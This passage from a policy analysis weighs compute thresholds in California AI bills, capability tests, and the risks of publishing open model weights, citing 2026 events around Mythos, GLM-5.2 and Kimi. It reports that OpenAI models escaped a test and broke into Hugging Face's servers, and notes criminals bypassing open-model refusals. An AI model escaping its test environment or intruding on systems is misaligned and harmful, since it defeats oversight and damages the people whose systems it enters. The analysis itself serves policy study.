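The coalition's other example of uncertainty was that the state's Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model. The coalition was right, because the bill let the agency replace the compute threshold starting in 2027. Arnold and Bernardo say the final bill allowed its thresholds to be updated only for inflation, but that is true only of the dollar threshold. A company planning a long training run would reasonably want to know how the agency might use its power to change the compute threshold.

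Together, this objection and the complaint about arbitrariness seem to count against any threshold, since a fixed number goes out of date and an adjustable one leaves developers uncertain. Ball describes a related dilemma. If officials keep raising the threshold to keep up with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If officials leave it unchanged, falling costs eventually bring much of the industry under the law.

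It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute then produces the same abilities. But if experience shows that models above the threshold are fairly harmless, that would be a reason to raise it.

Arnold and Bernardo think good drafting can make revision predictable. A law can set review dates, specify what evidence officials must consider, and limit how far the definition can change, for instance by restricting it to models that are the most advanced in at least one field. Officials could then correct the threshold without covering ordinary chatbots. SB 53 is more cautious because its yearly review is purely advisory. This gives developers plenty of warning, but the law will probably be out of date for longer.

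The two ways a threshold can become outdated need different fixes. When it catches too many companies, legislators can add a second condition, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue test. When it misses dangerous models, adding a condition like that doesn't help, because it can only shrink the group further. The law needs another way to cover those models, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25. That power is useful because developers can't be sure in advance how officials will use it, and the coalition would dislike it for the same reason.

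### Computing power across borders

The fourth objection comes from Thierer's 2023 study of existential risks, published four months before Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold. Its chapter on compute responds to the open letter that asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thierer argues that slowing advanced AI comes down to controlling compute, and that this is much harder than controlling weapons because computing power is everywhere and has endless uses, while uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few. He adds that code crosses borders easily, and cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware.

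Thierer also doubts that governments want to restrict themselves. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act to expand American computing. Britain had recently announced £900 million for a research facility and supercomputer, and on the day the pause letter appeared, it published a plan to "turbocharge growth" in AI. He adds that enforcing a worldwide limit might take mass surveillance, which could enable repression and would still miss some laboratories.

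That is a strong argument against a global cap on compute, but a much weaker one against laws like SB 53, which don't limit how much compute a company can use. They depend on developers to keep records and tell the truth about them, and Heim and Koessler note that cloud providers can check the amount of computing without seeing a company's secrets. The point about home hardware doesn't apply at this scale, because a graphics card sustaining 10^14 operations per second would take about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 of them.

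California can't make a Chinese laboratory file reports if the laboratory does no business in the state. But the federal government can use export controls on advanced chips to affect how much computing power the laboratory gets. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that most Chinese companies were short of compute because of these controls.

If Ball is right, outsiders can limit a country's computing power to some degree, a point Thierer plays down in his comparison with uranium. But Ball also thought the shortage gave those companies an obvious reason to use compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek released V3 that December. Chip controls may therefore slow foreign developers while also making a compute threshold a worse guide to what their models can do.

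### Measuring capability instead

If compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, regulators could use a closer measure, such as pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster.

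The effect on thresholds depends on the cause. If OpenAI mostly found better methods, a fixed compute threshold is going out of date faster than before. If it mostly trained bigger models, the threshold is working as intended, because it catches bigger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suspects a mixture of the two, in which OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. METR's chart can't separate the two causes because it plots loss against release dates.

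The chart also does not show a sevenfold acceleration in what models can do. Two broader capability measures show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Loss would be a better measure than compute in one respect, because it picks up gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers it for this reason. But it ignores reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit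 on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

The federal government has tried selecting models by what they can do. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access. Officials had considered going further, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, floated a licensing system like the FDA's for medicines.

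A hacking test should satisfy anyone who objects to compute only because it's a poor proxy. It doesn't satisfy Thierer's principle that the law should address what systems actually do, because it measures what a model could do. The order also didn't end complaints about uncertainty. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, welcomed the order's rejection of formal licensing but worried about officials' growing role in identifying frontier models. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance objects that nobody knows which models the order will cover. The coalition made a similar objection to SB 1047.

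The government's other actions that summer were even harder to predict. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported, and weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the magazine. State laws still mostly rely on compute, which is easier to plan around than a secret hacking test because a company can calculate before training whether it will exceed 10^26 operations.

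## Would restricting open models make people safer?

R Street's case for open models became much stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In its 2024 filing, R Street had warned that American restrictions would help foreign developers, citing Falcon as its main evidence. R1 was a better example because it competed with the leading American models and anyone could download it. A week after the release, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Thierer (2025), who testified about DeepSeek to a House science subcommittee that April.

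Thierer said he was "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have faced such a surprise yet. He now concluded that "traditional containment strategies won't work" and put open source first on a list of eight priorities, ahead of energy, skilled immigration and a federal law to override state AI rules.

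Thierer's argument is mostly about national power and values. R1 censors topics that the Chinese Communist Party dislikes, and Thierer fears that countries adopting cheap Chinese models will absorb the party's values. Open weights make this less worrying, since users who can remove a model's safeguards can also remove its censorship. But criminals might misuse a powerful open model, a risk that Thierer's statement barely discusses.

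### Wong's remedies

*Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (Wong, 2025), published the same month, deals with security more directly. Its main example is ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers exploited a flaw in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI programs. They could steal credentials, control servers and corrupt models. Wong also concedes that open projects are more vulnerable to data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data, and that responses to misuse can be slow because often nobody is in charge.

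Like the filing Wong wrote with Brandon Pugh a month earlier, the study calls for voluntary federal guidelines and for shielding developers, especially those of low-risk models, from liability when other people misuse their work. It also suggests more testing for open-weight models used in critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Under its proposals, Congress would fund partnerships with companies and universities to build tools for checking open models, and community boards would review reported problems and publish how they resolved them.

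Like the voluntary standards in Thierer's 2024 filing, these measures would mostly help honest users. For example, a hospital could check that nobody had tampered with its copy of a model. Wong also proposes guardrails that adapt to new kinds of misuse, but anyone who holds the weights could remove them. Wong doesn't specify the hardest part of the proposal, which is how much liability the developer of a high-risk model should face.

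Wong is fairly sympathetic to limits that companies set for themselves. He praises "controlled access", where users apply for a model and accept a licence, because it gives criminals fewer opportunities. His example is Meta's Llama, a poor one because the first version quickly leaked. Wong also calls tiered access, which reserves the most advanced features for certain users, a promising approach. R Street was less welcoming a year later, when Anthropic restricted access to a model for security reasons.

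### Did the Mythos perimeter fail?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that within weeks the capability was no longer limited to those organisations. As evidence, it reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved comparable results by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same codebases.

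Neither firm's report fits that description. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The public can use both, but their weights are secret. Vidoc gave them files containing flaws that Mythos had found and developers had since fixed. Each model divided a file into chunks, and separate agents searched each chunk. In three of five cases, at least one model found the same flaw. Both got only partway in the other two. Vidoc didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's full attack on FreeBSD, an operating system.

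Aisle did use open-weight models, along with some closed ones. But Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Aisle gave each model an isolated piece of flawed code with some context, so the models didn't have to search a codebase. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw in a single attempt, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. Three of the eight were Chinese, although R Street calls the models American-built.

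Stanislav Fort, Aisle's founder, added another test after a reader raised the problem of false alarms. Aisle gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone, while three reported a flaw every time. If one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, a model that flags every function produces 999 false alarms for each real flaw.

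Critics focused on how much help the models had received. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Aisle had told the models where to look and given them hints. It compares building an exploit to making a lockpick after someone has found the weakness in the lock. Fort replied in the essay's LessWrong comments that critics were confusing these small experiments with Aisle's working system, which has found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. That is a fair defence of Aisle, but it doesn't support R Street's claim about open models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the working system also uses proprietary models.

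Much of the ability to recognise flaws had therefore already spread, but the ability to turn them into attacks was rarer. Mythos produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. R Street is right that defenders needn't wait for an invitation to Glasswing, because they can do a lot just by recognising flaws, but attackers also need to be able to exploit them.

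### The June shutdown and GLM-5.2

R Street also argues that restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. Its main example is the Commerce Department's action against two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business, 2026).

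R Street's figure of 18 days is therefore right, and its complaint about reliability is reasonable. A company in Jakarta that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, whereas a company with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. But these were closed models, and the order worked because Anthropic controlled the only copies. The episode shows why customers might want open weights, but it is little evidence of whether publishing them is safe. R Street gives no figures for how many customers moved to Chinese models.

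R Street is referring to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It says the model performed "within one percentage point" of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. That is true on some benchmarks, but the gap is large on others, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office.

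| Test (higher is better) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

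CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released the weights on June 16. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

There is better evidence for R Street's narrower claim that security researchers found GLM-5.2 about as good as American models at discovering flaws. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on one common type of flaw, while Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 32%.

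The restrictions on Mythos stayed effective for longer than R Street suggests. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the best open model scored less than half as high at building attacks. The gap narrowed in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Restricting access to Mythos probably gave defenders a few months to fix flaws, and how much that helped depends on how many they fixed.

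### The case for holding weights back

The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them. If it instead holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, it can publish the weights later, and people will have lost some months of use.

The scores in the table also understate what open weights offer a criminal. CAISI turned off the American companies' outer filters to measure the models' full abilities. Someone using Opus 4.8 normally has to get past those filters, and Anthropic can close their account. With GLM-5.2, the user can remove the safeguards. Even with them in place, the model refused none of the ten tasks in CAISI's tests that involved building an attack, though it did refuse most openly malicious requests. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model without limits more useful than a stronger one with them.

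Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers were discussing on Russian-language forums how easily they could get around its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But running a private copy would take at least six Nvidia H200 chips, because the model's 753 billion weights fill 753 gigabytes at one byte each, and each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A serious criminal group can rent those chips, but needing them is still a barrier for a casual offender.

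Even Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, adopted a short version of the staged release that R Street criticises. It said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, and it gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is not long to fix software around the world, but Z.ai decided that some delay was worthwhile.

Delays also hurt defenders. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead, Axios reports. The incident is better evidence for R Street than the Vidoc and Aisle tests, because defenders had an urgent job and an open model did it. It also shows that keeping weights secret doesn't by itself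 make a model safe, since the models that broke in were OpenAI's.

There are options between banning the publication of weights and leaving open developers alone. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, is mainly concerned with copyright and privacy, but also objects to the idea that more openness will solve the problems of openness, on the grounds that it gives too little weight to the risk of deliberate misuse.

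That is a good argument against Wong's liability shields, since a developer with no liability has less reason to consider misuse before publishing. Identical liability rules would still burden open developers more, but open and closed developers can both test a model before release, so a duty to test would treat them alike.

The safety gained from a restriction depends mostly on what people can already download. An American ban on publishing a model weaker than GLM-5.2 would hinder criminals very little. But if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, anyone with the hardware would have had a model far better at building attacks than the best open one available two months later. R Street's claim that restrictions are futile is much more convincing for models weaker than existing open ones than for models far ahead of them.

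The claim also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their model weights. R Street says Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models, and concludes that America needs its own open models even more. That may be right commercially, but Chinese restrictions would strengthen the safety case for American restrictions, which would achieve more if nobody else was releasing comparable weights.

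### Can developers make open weights safer?

A developer can test an open model's worst-case risk by training it for harmful tasks before release, as a criminal might do afterward. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models.

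Those results helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. This kind of testing is a sensible way to apply the marginal-risk test, and it deals with removable safeguards by assuming that someone will remove them. But it depends on OpenAI trying as hard as a determined attacker would. It also covers only the tools available in August 2025, and people can combine the same weights with better software later.

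Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

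Filtering is much better than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less dangerous information for an attacker to unlock. But the filtered models could still use such information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, so the method might not work as well on a model a hundred times larger.

Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. A likely reason for the modest effect is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

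### Are the catastrophic harms still theoretical?

In their 2024 letter against SB 1047, the R Street Institute and its co-signatories called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical", noting that nobody had misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. There is still no publicly known case. But the letter also cited research finding that language models can't learn new skills independently and therefore pose no existential threat. Even then, that was weak evidence against the risk of misuse, because a person who misuses a model supplies the goal and can train it further.

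The letter's example was weapons of mass destruction, but SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the word "theoretical" is now harder to defend for those. OpenAI's models have broken into another company's servers, without OpenAI intending it. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't prove that open weights were responsible. Both incidents involved the kind of ability that could cause a catastrophe, though neither did.

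There are also reasons not to exaggerate the risk. A security consultant told Axios in June that much of the AI-generated malware researchers have seen isn't very good, because most criminals still lack the skill to use these models at scale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its public release caused no disaster. But OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users, so that release is less reassuring about open weights.

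The risk from biological weapons is more uncertain. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, argues that the real obstacles are laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and that Congress should strengthen biosecurity controls directly. Those controls would help against every attacker, including those who don't use AI. But Frank also says that closed models can provide much of the same text as open ones. That is harder to accept because GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models CAISI tested. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies had a commercial reason to dismiss that danger, so their judgement counts against calling it theoretical in 2026.

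### The distillation dispute

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training it on Fable's answers. He also alleged that Moonshot had evaded detection and used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that open source did not give anyone the right to take American intellectual property, and he raised the possibility of sanctions (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

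Kristian Stout replies that the alleged wrongdoing was fraud and smuggling, neither of which requires open weights. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout thinks companies like Anthropic are best placed to prevent such fraud, because they can see suspicious accounts and patterns of questions before any regulator can.

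A large group of companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on July 24. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

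R Street did not sign the letter, and *Model Panic* doesn't discuss distillation. But in his 2025 testimony, Thierer listed intellectual property theft among China's methods, so R Street could consistently support action against fraudulent accounts while opposing limits on open weights.

The accusation does create a problem for *Model Panic*, though. If Chinese developers improve their open models by copying answers from American closed ones, then blocking their access to the American models should slow them down, even if R Street is right that a perimeter can't contain a capability forever.
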